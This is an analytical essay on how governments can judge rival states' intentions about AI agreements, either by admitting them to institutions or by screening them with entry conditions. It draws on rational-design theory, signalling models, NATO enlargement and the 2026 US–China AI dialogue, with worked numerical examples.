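# Learning rivals' AI intentions by admitting them to institutions or by keeping them out

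## What is uncertain about a rival's AI intentions, and how could membership reduce the doubt?

An international agreement on advanced AI would ask governments to accept limits on a technology that many of them regard as a source of military and economic power. A government that accepts takes the risk that a rival will sign the same agreement and use the other side's restraint to get ahead. Whether the rival would do so depends on its intentions, meaning what it wants and would do if it could. There is less evidence of a state's intentions than of its abilities, which can be judged from things such as the chips it buys and the quality of the models its companies release.

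Scholars of international relations offer two broad accounts of how a government might learn a rival's intentions. The first is inclusion, which means admitting a state whose intentions are in doubt to an institution or standing dialogue and learning from what it does there. The second is screening, which means setting entry conditions that states with different intentions will respond to differently. The debate began over trade, alliances and arms control, long before anyone negotiated about AI. It became a practical matter for AI in September 2026, when the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on what they called super intelligence and to open a channel for reporting incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

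### Three kinds of uncertainty

In *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (2001), the political scientists Barbara Koremenos, Charles Lipson and Duncan Snidal asked why international institutions have such different rules. They argued that states design institutions deliberately to advance their own goals, and that different problems call for different designs. They used "institution" for any explicit arrangement that international actors negotiate and that prescribes, forbids or authorises behaviour, so both a two-country treaty with no staff and the World Health Organization count. One of the problems they considered is uncertainty, which they divided into three kinds.

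Uncertainty about behaviour means that states cannot see what others are doing. If governments agree not to pursue technologies that lead to biological weapons, some may be unable to tell whether the others comply. Similarly, states may not know whether a country has secretly trained an AI model that an agreement forbids.

Uncertainty about the state of the world means that nobody knows what an action will lead to, even if everyone is honest. For example, several governments claim the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea, and they would have to reach any settlement without knowing how much oil lies there. With AI, nobody knows exactly how dangerous a given model would be, or whether a given test would catch the danger.

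Rational-design writers call intentions "preferences". Uncertainty about preferences means that governments do not know what their counterparts want. Koremenos and her co-authors asked whether India tested nuclear weapons because it wanted to gain at Pakistan's expense or to defend itself against China. The dispute between inclusion and screening is about this kind of uncertainty.

The distinction matters because a remedy for one kind of uncertainty may not reduce another. A central body that collects reports can reduce uncertainty about behaviour, and rules that allow later renegotiation help when conditions turn out differently than expected. Rules about who may join can reduce uncertainty about preferences, but not about facts such as how much oil is under the Spratlys. Koremenos and colleagues observed that in the later years of the Cold War there was little uncertainty about the two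 superpowers' forces but a great deal about their aims. Similarly, an intelligence service could count every data centre in a rival country and still not know what that country's government would do with an agreement.

In practice the three are mixed together. When European governments restricted imports of American beef from hormone-treated cattle, it was unclear whether they were protecting consumers or their own farmers' profits. A panel of the World Trade Organization (WTO) settled a scientific part of the dispute by ruling that the hormones posed no health threat. Labelling the beef and letting shoppers choose might have avoided the question of motive, but nobody was sure the labels could be enforced. AI safety rules invite the same suspicion, since a rule that burdens foreign companies more than domestic ones may be a sincere safety measure or a trade weapon, and its wording will often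 fit either.

### Limits for both sides, or only for the other

For AI, the question about a rival's preferences is whether it wants safety limits that bind both sides or limits that slow only its opponent.

An exchange in September 2026 shows how hard it is to judge a rival's AI intentions from outside. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, a leading American AI developer, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their AI models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. He wanted governments, including China's, to coordinate globally. But he also insisted that a slowdown must not let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* (2026). He backed continued restrictions on selling China advanced chips and chipmaking equipment.

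Chinese officials and state media saw the chip restrictions as the proposal's purpose. The state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay "a 'Cold War playbook' for the AI sector", and a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that fearmongering and confrontation would only disrupt global governance of AI. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) quotes Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute on the difficulty. If Washington wants China's cooperation on safety while restricting its access to computing power, she asked, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

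She cannot tell from the policies alone. An American government determined to stay ahead no matter what would keep its chip restrictions, but it would also keep them, as insurance, if it sincerely wanted mutual limits and did not trust China to honor them. China's intentions are also unclear. Chinese leader Xi Jinping has called for a global framework for governing AI. A China that wanted common rules would do that, but so would one that hoped the framework would loosen American controls while its own laboratories caught up.

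A state also does not always want one thing. Amodei speaks for a company, and President Trump took the opposite line. The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026) reports that Trump described efforts to slow AI as part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China eclipse the United States. In China, the foreign ministry spoke of working together, while a senior security official accused "certain nations" of using their lead in AI to hinder other countries' innovation. The theories that follow mostly treat each state as a single actor with settled aims. This makes the argument easier to work through, but it can mislead when a government is divided or about to change.

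### Why official statements do not settle it

James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), explained why asking a rival about its intentions fails even between perfectly rational governments. In his example from 1914, German leaders misjudged whether Russia and, above all, Britain would fight if Austria attacked Serbia. Fearon considered why they did not simply ask London and St Petersburg.

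In Fearon's model, state A can seize part of what is in dispute, and state B can then accept the loss or go to war. A does not know how bad a war would be for B, so it does not know how much it can take without provoking one. B can announce beforehand which interests it would fight for, but A ignores the announcement. If A believed it and took less whenever B sounded determined, B would always sound determined, because it would lose nothing by doing so and would get a better result. The risk of war is therefore the same as if B had kept silent.

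The same reasoning applies to AI, with one change. In Fearon's account, states mostly exaggerate their readiness to fight, whereas a state that planned to exploit an AI agreement would play down its ambitions. Fearon also allows that states may hide their willingness to fight so as not to look like aggressors. Suppose that Washington would relax its chip restrictions if Beijing declared that it wanted limits for both sides. Beijing would then make the declaration whether or not it meant it, so Washington would learn nothing from it.

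Trump and Xi met in the Chinese city of Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. Xinhua, the Chinese government's news agency, reported more loosely that Xi said the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Neither Bessent nor Xinhua described an inspection, a penalty or a weapon that either army would have to give up. The promise may be sincere, but a government that intended to break it would have had no reason to refuse it.

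### Types and signals

Game theorists describe this situation using a player's type, a characteristic that the player knows and the others cannot see. For AI agreements, two types are enough to begin with. A cooperative type would keep an agreement, and an exploitative type would use it for advantage. Real governments fall somewhere between, and may be cooperative about one danger, such as terrorists making biological weapons with AI, and exploitative about another.

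Cheap talk is a statement that any type of state can make without losing anything. A costly signal is an act that an exploitative state would lose too much by copying. Fearon listed five ways governments commonly make their announcements costly: building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliance treaties, supporting troops in a foreign country, and saying things in public that would lose a leader support at home if they proved false. All of these show resolve. A state that wants to show restraint needs different acts, such as opening its facilities to inspectors or giving up a capability it could have used.

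A burdensome act reveals a rival's intentions only to the extent that a cooperative state is more likely to perform it than an exploitative one. Suppose that American officials think a rival is equally likely to be cooperative or exploitative. If both types would certainly sign a declaration, a signature leaves the odds at fifty-fifty. Now suppose that nine in ten cooperative states would accept inspectors, but only three in ten exploitative ones. Out of a hundred rivals, fifty of each type, 45 cooperative and 15 exploitative states would accept, so acceptance raises the chance that the rival is cooperative from 50 to 75 per cent. Refusal lowers it to about 12 per cent (5 out of 40). These numbers are only an illustration. No government knows the true ones, and much of the debate about AI institutions is about what they would be.

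Still, Fearon noted that cheap talk can affect the outcome in some kinds of bargaining. It is most likely to help where both sides would lose from a misunderstanding. For example, a government whose AI system has malfunctioned and disrupted a foreign network has good reason to say quickly that it was an accident, and the other side has good reason to listen. Such an announcement can prevent a crisis, but it does much less to show what either government wants from an agreement.

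### Two answers

The case for inclusion starts from the view that institutions help states learn about one another. The standard source is Robert Keohane's *After Hegemony* (1984), which even the rational-design writers cite when they call reducing uncertainty among participants "a major function of institutions". A member has to report, answer questions and deal repeatedly with the same partners, so the others learn from its conduct. Constructivists, who hold that states acquire their aims partly from one another, add that taking part may change what a member wants. There is also a practical argument. *Rational Design* (Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal 2001), a review of the eight case studies in their project, gives the example of a river that German factories pollute upstream of the Dutch. An institution that excluded Germany would fail to address the problem, and an AI agreement without one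 of the two countries that build the most capable systems would have the same defect. Beijing's position that all parties should work together on AI is close to this view, although a state that wants to be let in has reason to say so whatever its intentions.

The case for screening is that members should learn a state's intentions before trusting it, because they learn nothing about a state that gets in too easily. Its main proponents are Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, who conjecture that membership grows more restrictive as uncertainty about preferences rises, and Andrew Kydd, who studied the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) for the same project. On this view, applicants are sorted by what they must give up, change or reveal in order to join. It matters to sort them correctly before they enter because, as Koremenos and colleagues observed, institutions rarely expel anyone. In the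 debate over AI, the nearest proposal comes from Amodei, who argued in June 2026 for a coalition of democracies that would share chips among its members, deny them to outsiders, and gradually admit less like-minded countries "prepared to meet the coalition's standards". His reasons concern leverage, however. He wants membership to be attractive enough to draw countries in, and he does not present the entry standards as a way to learn what applicants want.

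### What different forms of inclusion reveal

Inclusion can mean very different things, and the forms it takes do not reveal equal amounts.

Attending a summit reveals the least about a state's intentions. It requires only a few days and a signature on a statement that the delegation's own diplomats helped to draft. Some permanent bodies require little more. Koremenos and her co-authors gave the example of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum, which mainly organises meetings and collates information for its members. An exploitative state can attend such meetings indefinitely, so the others learn little from its presence, though they might learn something from its absence.

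A standing bilateral dialogue can reveal more, because the same officials meet repeatedly and can compare what they heard last time with what has happened since. The White House said the new US–China dialogue would meet by November 2026 (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Before leaving for Shenzhen, Bessent said it aimed to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgment in control, and set up a direct channel for the two countries to warn each other of serious incidents (Mint, 2026, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). He added that neither country should have illusions about their differences.

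The incident channel is the most informative item on that list, because a government that has an AI accident must choose whether to report it. If one side found out from its own intelligence that the other had kept quiet about a serious accident, it would learn something about its partner, but the evidence would be ambiguous. A cooperative government might also stay silent out of embarrassment, or because the accident exposed a secret programme. Each side also decides for itself what to report.

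Membership reveals the most about a rival's intentions when the treaty includes inspection. Inspectors learn what a member does, and a state's willingness to let them in is already evidence about its goals. Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal made this second point about the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. A treaty with inspection therefore combines both accounts of how governments learn, with screening at entry and observation afterwards. No such treaty governs AI. Amodei's plan for AI companies gives some idea of what inspection would involve. He wants outside evaluators to work permanently inside each firm, with access like an employee's, and to check whether it follows the safety practices it claims. For rival governments, granting that much access would be a far larger concession.

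The main difficulty with the more revealing forms of membership is that states are reluctant to disclose information that would make them vulnerable. A rival's inspectors in an AI laboratory might see its methods as well as its safety record, so a cooperative government could refuse them solely because it feared espionage. The more such governments there are, the less a refusal proves, and the 12 per cent in the arithmetic above would rise back towards 50.

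## How does a price of admission reveal what a state wants?

Koremenos and colleagues' conjecture about screening, labelled M2, is that membership becomes more restrictive as uncertainty about preferences grows. They called it a conjecture because they reasoned from a few assumptions, such as that states act in their own interest and dislike risk, without proving it formally. Under M2, if two groups of states face the same problem and differ only in how well their members know one another's aims, the group with more doubt should set stricter rules of entry.

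"The Rational Design of International Institutions" offers two conjectures that predict restrictive membership. M1 concerns enforcement. It assumes that states share a goal but are tempted to cheat, and a small club that keeps the benefits for its members gives each of them a reason to contribute. M2 supposes that some states do not share the goal. A club can screen out those states only if it has a benefit to withhold, because no state would make concessions to join if it did just as well outside. An alliance can refuse to defend a non-member, but countries that stop making ozone-depleting chemicals protect everyone, so they cannot withhold that benefit from outsiders.

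### Schooling as a signal

The economist Michael Spence developed the mechanism behind M2 in the 1970s to explain why employers care about education. Suppose employers cannot tell productive applicants from unproductive ones, and a productive worker is worth 2 to them and an unproductive one 1. A unit of schooling costs an unproductive person 1 but costs a productive person, who finds studying easier, only 0.5. Employers pay 2 to anyone with enough schooling and 1 to everyone else.

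If employers ask for 1.5 units, a productive worker spends 0.75 on schooling and keeps 1.25, more than the 1 she would earn without it. An unproductive worker would keep only 0.5, so he does not study. Any requirement between 1 and 2 units has the same effect. The schooling teaches nothing useful in this example, and employers learn from it only because it costs unproductive workers more.

Game theorists call this outcome separating, because the types act differently and so reveal themselves. If employers asked for only half a unit, everyone would study, and employers would learn nothing from a certificate. That outcome is called pooling, because the types act alike.

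Koremenos and colleagues compare joining an institution to schooling, since meeting the requirements can reveal something about the applicant. The World Trade Organization expects applicants to bring their main economic rules into line with its own. NATO expects political reforms at home and armed forces that meet an agreed standard. A government that planned to break the rules later would have less reason to meet these requirements. If this price of admission is too low, membership reveals nothing about the member. Demanding requirements can also make staying outside informative, and Koremenos and colleagues think a refusal to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is an example.

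### A worked example

An institution's benefits might be worth 10 to a cooperative state and 6 to an exploitative one, which gains less because it does not care about the institution's purpose. Both face the same price of admission, and each joins if membership is worth more to it than that price. The last column of the table shows a different exploitative state that values membership at 14 because it can take technical know-how from the other members and use it against them.

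| Price of admission | Cooperative state (values membership at 10) | Exploitative state (values it at 6) | Exploitative state that can take know-how (values it at 14) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Joins and gains 6 | Joins and gains 2 | Joins and gains 10 |
| 8 | Joins and gains 2 | Stays out, since it would lose 2 | Joins and gains 6 |
| 12 | Stays out, since it would lose 2 | Stays out, since it would lose 6 | Joins and gains 2 |

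When the exploitative state values membership at 6, a price of 8 keeps it out and admits the cooperative state, as does any other price between 6 and 10. The members have no reason to choose a price near 10, since that would use up almost everything the cooperative state gains by joining. They learn nothing from a price of 4, which both states would pay, or from a price of 12, which neither would.

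No uniform price admits the cooperative state while keeping out an exploitative state that can take know-how. At 10 or below, both join. Between 10 and 14, only the exploitative state joins, so raising the price makes the membership worse. This case matters most for institutions whose members share valuable technology, because the state most eager to join may have the worst plans.

Spence's example suggests solving this problem with a requirement that burdens the two states differently. Suppose members must accept inspection, which lowers the cooperative state's payoff by 3 and the exploitative state's by 15. The cooperative state has little to hide and gives up some privacy and staff time, whereas the exploitative state would expose the activities it wanted to join for. The cooperative state therefore gains 7 by joining, while the exploitative state would lose 1 and stays away.

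The margin is only 1, so if the exploitative state valued the know-how slightly more, at 16, it would accept even the inspectors. Members could then add an ordinary fee of 3, which would leave the cooperative state with a gain of 4 and turn the exploitative state's gain of 1 into a loss of 2. They could also withhold their most sensitive know-how from newcomers. If that brought the exploitative state's valuation back down to 6, the uniform price of 8 would work again.

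### The willing state that cannot pay

The analysis so far assumes that a cooperative state can afford the price of admission. But a poor country may want to meet a standard and lack the officials, laboratories or money to do so. If a requirement priced at 8 costs such a country 11, it stays out, even though it would have kept every promise.

Exclusion also harms the reputation of a cooperative state that cannot pay. Suppose a hundred states apply, fifty of each type, and ten of the cooperative ones cannot pay. Forty states join, all of them cooperative, and sixty stay outside, of which ten are cooperative. A member that knows only that a state is outside will put the chance that it is cooperative at one in six, down from one in two before admission. The ten cooperative states left outside now look like probable cheats because they are poor.

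The World Trade Organization partly accounts for differences in applicants' ability to meet its terms by giving some categories of applicant more time or special terms, as Koremenos and colleagues note. But any state can claim to be poor, and an exploitative one will do so if that gets it easier terms. Members therefore need separate evidence of an applicant's ability to meet the terms, such as the size of its budget or civil service, which is harder to fake than its aims.

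It is also not always a mistake to keep out a state that is willing to comply but unable to. The political scientists George Downs and David Rocke, whom the three authors cite, considered a treaty among three states in which the third may be unable to comply. Each time it fails, the other two must suspend their own cooperation to punish it. An honest member with a weak administration could therefore do as much damage as a dishonest one.

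### Why more doubt should mean stricter entry

Screening has a downside, and a calculation shows when it is still worthwhile. Suppose that existing members gain 4 from admitting a cooperative state and lose 10 from admitting an exploitative one. They can run a test, which loses them 0.3. It keeps out every exploitative applicant, but also one in five of the cooperative ones.

If the members are 95 per cent sure that an applicant is cooperative, they should admit it without a test. Admitting it is worth 3.3 to them on average and testing it is worth only 2.7, because the test would mostly exclude cooperative applicants. If they think the odds are even, they lose 3 on average by admitting it without a test and gain 1.3 by testing it. If they are 95 per cent sure that it is exploitative, the test is not worth running and they should refuse it. With these numbers, testing is the best choice when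 members put the chance that an applicant is cooperative between about 9 and 90 per cent.

In this sense, doubt makes screening worthwhile. The calculation also shows a gap in M2. Members who are certain that an applicant is hostile will exclude it too, so exclusion does not prove that members are unsure.

The answer also depends on how much the members value a cooperative newcomer. Suppose one is worth 40 to them and a candidate is as likely to be cooperative as not. Admitting every candidate then yields an expected gain of 15, and testing yields 15.7, so the two choices are nearly equal. Open admission would be better only if the test turned away more cooperative states. The more valuable each cooperative state is, the more the members lose by turning one away by mistake.

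### Weak commitments and the cost of making them

Signing an agreement that requires little of its members doesn't reveal what a state wants, because both types of state will sign it. The burden that separates them then has to come from something else, such as the procedure by which a government binds itself.

An American president can conclude an international agreement as a treaty, which needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, or as an executive agreement, which does not. In *The President and International Commitments* (2005), the political scientist Lisa Martin argued that the difficulty of winning Senate consent helps a president who intends to keep a promise. An unreliable president would not spend so much political effort on a commitment he expected to abandon, so foreign governments can take a treaty as a sign of serious intent. By the same reasoning, a president who uses an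 executive agreement for an important commitment gives them some cause for doubt. Many scholars had assumed instead that presidents choose executive agreements to get round an unfriendly Senate.

The signal from ratifying a treaty depends on a legislature that can reject it. A government that controls its parliament can ratify easily, so its ratification reveals less, and partners have to look for other steps that are hard for it to take. Ratification also reveals only the current leader's intentions, and a successor may want to leave a treaty that a sincere president worked hard to pass.

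### Kydd's model of NATO enlargement

*Trust Building, Trust Breaking* (Kydd, 2001) applies the idea of a price of admission to NATO, the alliance that the United States, Canada and ten European countries founded in 1949, largely to defend Western Europe against the Soviet Union. *Reconsidering NATO expansion* (Marten, 2017) attributes the pressure to enlarge NATO after the Cold War to Central and Eastern European states desperate to leave Russia's sphere of influence. In 1995 NATO published what it expected of applicants, including a working democracy, a market economy, civilian control of the armed forces, fair treatment of minorities and peaceful settlement of disputes with neighbours. Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joined in March 1999.

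Kydd wanted to explain why NATO made entry demanding for countries that were eager to join, and what admitting them would do to relations with Russia. In his account, none of the three parties (NATO, the applicants and Russia) can see whether the others are trustworthy. Kydd calls a state trustworthy if it prefers mutual cooperation to taking advantage of a partner, so his trustworthy and untrustworthy states correspond to the cooperative and exploitative types.

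Each party cooperates only if the probability it gives to the other being trustworthy is above a threshold, which depends on what it would lose by trusting the wrong partner. Suppose Russia receives 4 if it and NATO both cooperate, 2 if it refuses while NATO cooperates, and 1 if neither cooperates. If Russia cooperates and NATO takes advantage of it, Russia loses 3. Russia then does better by cooperating only if it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that NATO is trustworthy.

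NATO faced a screening problem because a new member might use the alliance's protection to press its own disputes. Several countries in the region had disputes over borders and Hungarian minorities outside Hungary, and a government that valued pursuing those disputes more than membership would not drop them. Hungary signed treaties on these issues with Slovakia in 1995 and Romania in 1996. Slovakia's government under Vladimír Mečiar fell short of NATO's democratic standards, and the alliance did not invite Slovakia to join in 1997.

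The problem is harder because Russia does not know whether NATO wants a stable Eastern Europe or an advantage over Russia. Either kind of alliance might admit Poland, but a hostile one has more reason to, so enlargement makes Russia more suspicious. The dilemma in Kydd's title is that enlargement can build trust between NATO and its new members while breaking trust with Russia.

Strict admission criteria can ease the dilemma because they are less attractive to a hostile alliance. An alliance that mainly wanted positions near Russia's border would admit any country in a useful location without waiting for it to reform its courts or settle a dispute over minorities. New members that have made peace with their neighbours are also less likely to draw the alliance into a conflict with Russia.

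The next table applies this reasoning to illustrative numbers, which are not Kydd's. Russia initially thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that NATO is trustworthy, just above the two-thirds it needs.

| What NATO does | Chance that a trustworthy NATO does this | Chance that a hostile NATO does this | Russia's belief afterwards that NATO is trustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not enlarge | 40% | 10% | 90% |
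| Enlarges with strict criteria | 50% | 30% | 80% |
| Enlarges with loose criteria | 10% | 60% | 28% |

If Russia saw only that NATO had enlarged, and could not judge the admission criteria, its confidence in NATO would fall from 70 to 61 per cent and it would stop cooperating. If Russia could see that the criteria were strict, its confidence would rise to 80 per cent. Loose criteria would end cooperation unless Russia had been at least 92 per cent confident at the start. If Russia's initial confidence were well below two-thirds, it would not be cooperating anyway, so NATO would face no dilemma. The dilemma arises when Russia is inclined to trust NATO but has not made up its mind.

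Strict criteria don't reassure a rival if a hostile alliance could apply them without giving up anything it wants. Poland was the largest of the three new members and the most important for any military plan against Russia, and it met the criteria. A Russian official could reasonably answer that an alliance hostile to Russia would have admitted Poland under the same rules, so the rules were no evidence of NATO's motives.

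### Sign of belonging or test of intentions?

Frank Schimmelfennig gave a rival account in *NATO Enlargement: A Constructivist Explanation* (1998). He regarded NATO as the military organisation of a community of liberal democracies. He argued that the criteria identified which countries had come to share the community's values, and that members admitted those countries because they belonged. He doubted that self-interest could explain the decision, since the old members faced no pressing threat in the 1990s and the newcomers would add little to their defence. In later work he stressed that Central European governments presented themselves as liberal countries returning to the West and reminded the allies of the principles NATO claimed to defend, which made it embarrassing to refuse them.

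Looking at who got in does little to separate these explanations, because a country that had settled its disputes and held fair elections would pass both as a cooperative type and as a fellow liberal. NATO's earlier history is more helpful. Portugal was a dictatorship when it became a founding member in 1949, but the allies needed territory and bases against the Soviet Union and asked fewer questions. If shared values had decided membership, the dictatorship should have kept Portugal out. The calculation above fits better, since members who gain a great deal from a newcomer should be more willing to tolerate a doubtful one. But Portugal does not show that NATO used its criteria in the 1990s to discover anything, since a club in a strong position can be choosy simply because it has less need of new members.

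Marten offers a third explanation, based on American domestic politics. A few officials in Bill Clinton's White House pushed NATO enlargement through before its many opponents in the government could organise, while congressional Republicans urged Clinton on during the 1994 midterm campaign. By her account, the policy became irreversible in the late summer and autumn of 1994, about a year before NATO published its entry criteria. Doubts about the applicants may therefore have shaped the conditions of entry, but the commitment to enlarge came first.

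The price of admission also reveals less when applicants are eager to join. NATO's protection was worth a great deal to a country that feared Russia, and a government that cared little about free courts might have reformed them to get it. In the terms of the first table, membership may have been worth 14 to everyone. Passing the criteria would then show how much a country wanted protection, but reveal much less about how it would behave after joining. Even a sincere government can also lose an election. Hungary met NATO's criteria in the 1990s, and a later Hungarian government held up Sweden's entry until February 2024.

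### What Russia's reaction shows

Russia's leaders have often blamed NATO enlargement for the breakdown of relations with the West. Vladimir Putin complained about it in a speech in Munich in 2007 and cited it after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. The American diplomat George Kennan had warned in 1997 that enlargement would be a fateful mistake, and the political scientist John Mearsheimer argued in 2014 that it was the root of the crisis over Ukraine. If this view is right, Kydd's dilemma was real and strict membership criteria did not solve it.

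Other evidence suggests that Russia was less opposed to NATO enlargement. In June 2002 Putin said that admitting the Baltic states would be "no tragedy" as long as no new military infrastructure came with it. Michael McFaul, Barack Obama's ambassador to Russia, says he never heard Russian leaders complain about enlargement while he worked for Obama. But leaders complain selectively, and their silence in meetings with McFaul is weaker evidence than Putin's public speeches, though those speeches had a domestic audience.

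Marten asked what would have happened if NATO had not admitted the three countries in 1999. She limited herself to alternatives that policymakers had seriously considered, and used published sources and interviews with American and Russian officials. The most realistic alternative was the Partnership for Peace, a programme of military cooperation with non-members that might have slowed enlargement if its supporters had argued for it earlier and better. She doubts that the programme would have saved the West's relationship with Russia.

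Her main reason is that angry Russian nationalism gained strength as the Soviet bloc and then the Soviet Union collapsed, and it forced liberals in Moscow to temper their policies years before NATO considered expanding. In terms of Kydd's model, Russia's trust may already have been too low for enlargement to destroy much cooperation. She concedes that enlargement made the hostility worse.

Marten also argues that Russian politicians minded the loss of status more than any military danger, and that Western airstrikes angered them more than NATO's enlargement did. They knew that nuclear weapons protected Russia from the kind of bombing NATO carried out elsewhere, but they saw each campaign as a sign that Russia's opinion no longer counted. This is a problem for the model, in which Russia cares about what NATO might do to it and updates its belief accordingly. A government can be sure that an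 alliance will not attack and still resent being left out of the decisions. Strict criteria do not ease that resentment and may worsen it, since they publicly rank the countries that qualify above one that does not.

NATO began bombing Yugoslavia on 24 March 1999, twelve days after Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joined, so a Russian who lost trust in NATO that spring could have been reacting to either event.

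Marten's study covers the first round of enlargement, and its conclusions do not necessarily apply to Ukraine. In December 2021, two months before its full-scale invasion, Russia demanded a written guarantee that NATO would expand no further. Yet in 2022 Putin said that the entry of Sweden and Finland, which has a long border with Russia, posed no direct threat in itself, and again objected mainly to military infrastructure. Russia's reaction has varied with the country concerned. Kydd's two-type model cannot explain this variation by itself, because it treats enlargement as evidence only about NATO and leaves out how much Russia wants to control the country that is joining.

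### How strong is the evidence for M2?

The project's organisers judged that their case studies gave M2 strong support. Duffield (2003), in *The Limits of "Rational Design"*, found that this judgement rested on two cases, one of which was Kydd's study of NATO. Duffield objected that the study's support for M2 follows from a formal model that assumes different levels of uncertainty, and that Kydd did not carefully establish from the historical evidence how uncertain the allies were. The model shows that doubt about preferences could lead to strict criteria, but it cannot show that this happened in NATO.

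The other case was James Morrow's study of treaties on prisoners of war. Duffield pointed out that these treaties do not restrict membership, since any state can ratify them. A defender of M2 could answer that a treaty open to everyone may still have a price of admission, namely the duties it imposes, and that some states decline to accept them. That answer preserves the signalling logic but gives up the conjecture, which predicted that members would tighten the rules of entry.

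Duffield also complained more broadly that the project gave its contributors no common way to measure uncertainty. They usually recorded only whether it was present, but there is always some uncertainty between governments, so a conjecture about what happens when it increases needs a measure of how much there is. Contributors also measured membership differently. Kydd looked at how strict the criteria were, and another author counted how many states joined.

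The framework also left out power as a cause in its own right. This omission is serious for M2, because a rich alliance with a queue of applicants can set strict entry terms whether or not it doubts their intentions. The organisers replied in their concluding article that their framework was compatible with considerations of power. Barbara Koremenos and Duncan Snidal answered Duffield directly in *Moving Forward, One Step at a Time* (2003), defending the choice to start with simple relationships and refine them as research progressed. Duffield thought most of the faults could be repaired. Repairing M2 would require evidence of how much members knew about applicants' aims, gathered separately from the entry rules that this knowledge is supposed to explain.

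Even if governments do respond to doubt about preferences, they need not do so by restricting membership. Another conjecture from Koremenos and colleagues, M3, predicts more inclusive membership when states quarrel over how to divide the gains, because adding members gives them more ways to trade and makes each rival's relative advantage less important. M2 and M3 therefore make opposite predictions for rivals that both doubt one another's aims and quarrel over gains, and Duffield noted that the project doesn't explain which design to expect when several could serve.

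He also noted an alternative in Lisa Martin's earlier article *Interests, Power, and Multilateralism* (1992). Martin argued that states that would all prefer to cooperate, but fear that their partners would not, can use a formal organisation to exchange information about their preferences. This approach addresses the same doubt but leaves membership open and relies on what states can learn from one another inside.

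## What can members learn about a state once it is inside?

Martin's alternative works only if a state reveals something about its aims after it joins. Members see its conduct through reports and inspections, and through repeated dealings in which it could cheat. They can soundly infer its intentions from that conduct only under certain conditions.

### What reports and inspections supply

The usual starting point is Keohane's (1982) *The Demand for International Regimes*, which borrowed from the economics of markets in which sellers know more than buyers. A buyer who cannot tell a sound used car from a bad one may refuse to buy, even though a sale would have suited both sides. Governments considering an agreement face the same problem, because the states most eager to join may be those that expect to take out more than they put in. International regimes, Keohane's term for shared rules and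 procedures in an area such as trade, make agreements easier partly because they supply information that governments could not otherwise get.

Keohane thought that governments need to know more than a partner's resources and formal negotiating position. They also need to know how the partner sees the situation, what it intends, and whether it would keep the agreement if conditions turned against it. They must "know their partners, not merely know about them". Formal diplomacy rarely provides this knowledge, because diplomats are trained to convey only what their governments want conveyed. Keohane put more faith in continuing contact between working-level officials, some of it unauthorised. Officials who have dealt with one another for years may see the other government's internal papers and question its assumptions, which gives them a good idea of what it is likely to do.

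Governments that keep outsiders away from their decision-making should therefore find it harder to cooperate, because potential partners trust them less. Keohane expected the same when an issue becomes prominent in domestic politics and political appointees take it over from career officials. Both conditions hold for AI, since China's leaders make decisions in private and the US president himself campaigns against efforts to slow the technology. Keohane's main examples of institutions rich in informal contact were the postwar trade and monetary systems, which the United States ran largely with its allies. A US–China institution would start with far less informal contact.

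A central body can supply information without such contact. Koremenos and colleagues cite the International Coffee Organization, which compiled importing countries' reports of exporters' coffee shipments, so members did not have to rely on the exporters' own reports. A central body can also help members interpret what they see. A state may miss a report because it is cheating or because its ministry is understaffed, and members who cannot tell which may punish an honest partner. WTO members need authorisation before they retaliate against one another, so others are unlikely to mistake retaliation for a new breach of the rules.

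Keohane adds that governments gain less from deception when they deal with each other on many issues, because a government cheated on one issue can retaliate on another. This is a good reason to expect members to behave better, but it also means their good behaviour reveals less about their intentions, since an exploitative state has the same reason to behave well.

### What a good record proves

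Members can use Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability used earlier for inspectors, to work out how much they can learn from a partner's record. After each observation, they multiply the odds that the partner is cooperative by the chance that a cooperative state would have acted that way, divided by the chance that an exploitative state would have.

Suppose members think a new entrant is equally likely to be cooperative or exploitative. In each round of dealings, a cooperative state complies 95 per cent of the time, because even a willing government sometimes makes mistakes. An exploitative state complies 60 per cent of the time. One compliant round multiplies the odds that the entrant is cooperative by 95/60, or about 1.6.

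| What members have seen | Chance that the state is cooperative |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% |
| One compliant round | 61% |
| Three compliant rounds | 80% |
| Five compliant rounds | 91% |
| A violation in the first round | 11% |
| Five compliant rounds, then a violation | 55% |

A single violation outweighs several rounds of compliance because an exploitative state is eight times as likely as other states to commit one (40 per cent against 5). A state that violated the agreement in the first round would need to comply for five rounds before members' confidence in it rose back above half.

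The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that an exploitative state complies 60 per cent of the time. If it instead copies a cooperative state perfectly, complying 95 per cent of the time, members' confidence that it is cooperative stays at 50 per cent however many rounds they observe. If half of exploitative states are perfect imitators and the other half comply 60 per cent of the time, five compliant rounds raise confidence to about 65 per cent. Further rounds cannot raise it above 67 per cent, because they help rule out the states that cheat more often but not the imitators.

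An exploitative state will behave like a cooperative one when cheating now would gain it little, or when good behaviour will bring a better opportunity to cheat later. Members can therefore learn about a state's intentions from its compliance only when it has passed up something an exploitative state would have wanted. They learn nothing, for example, when a state keeps a promise not to build an AI system that neither side yet knows how to build.

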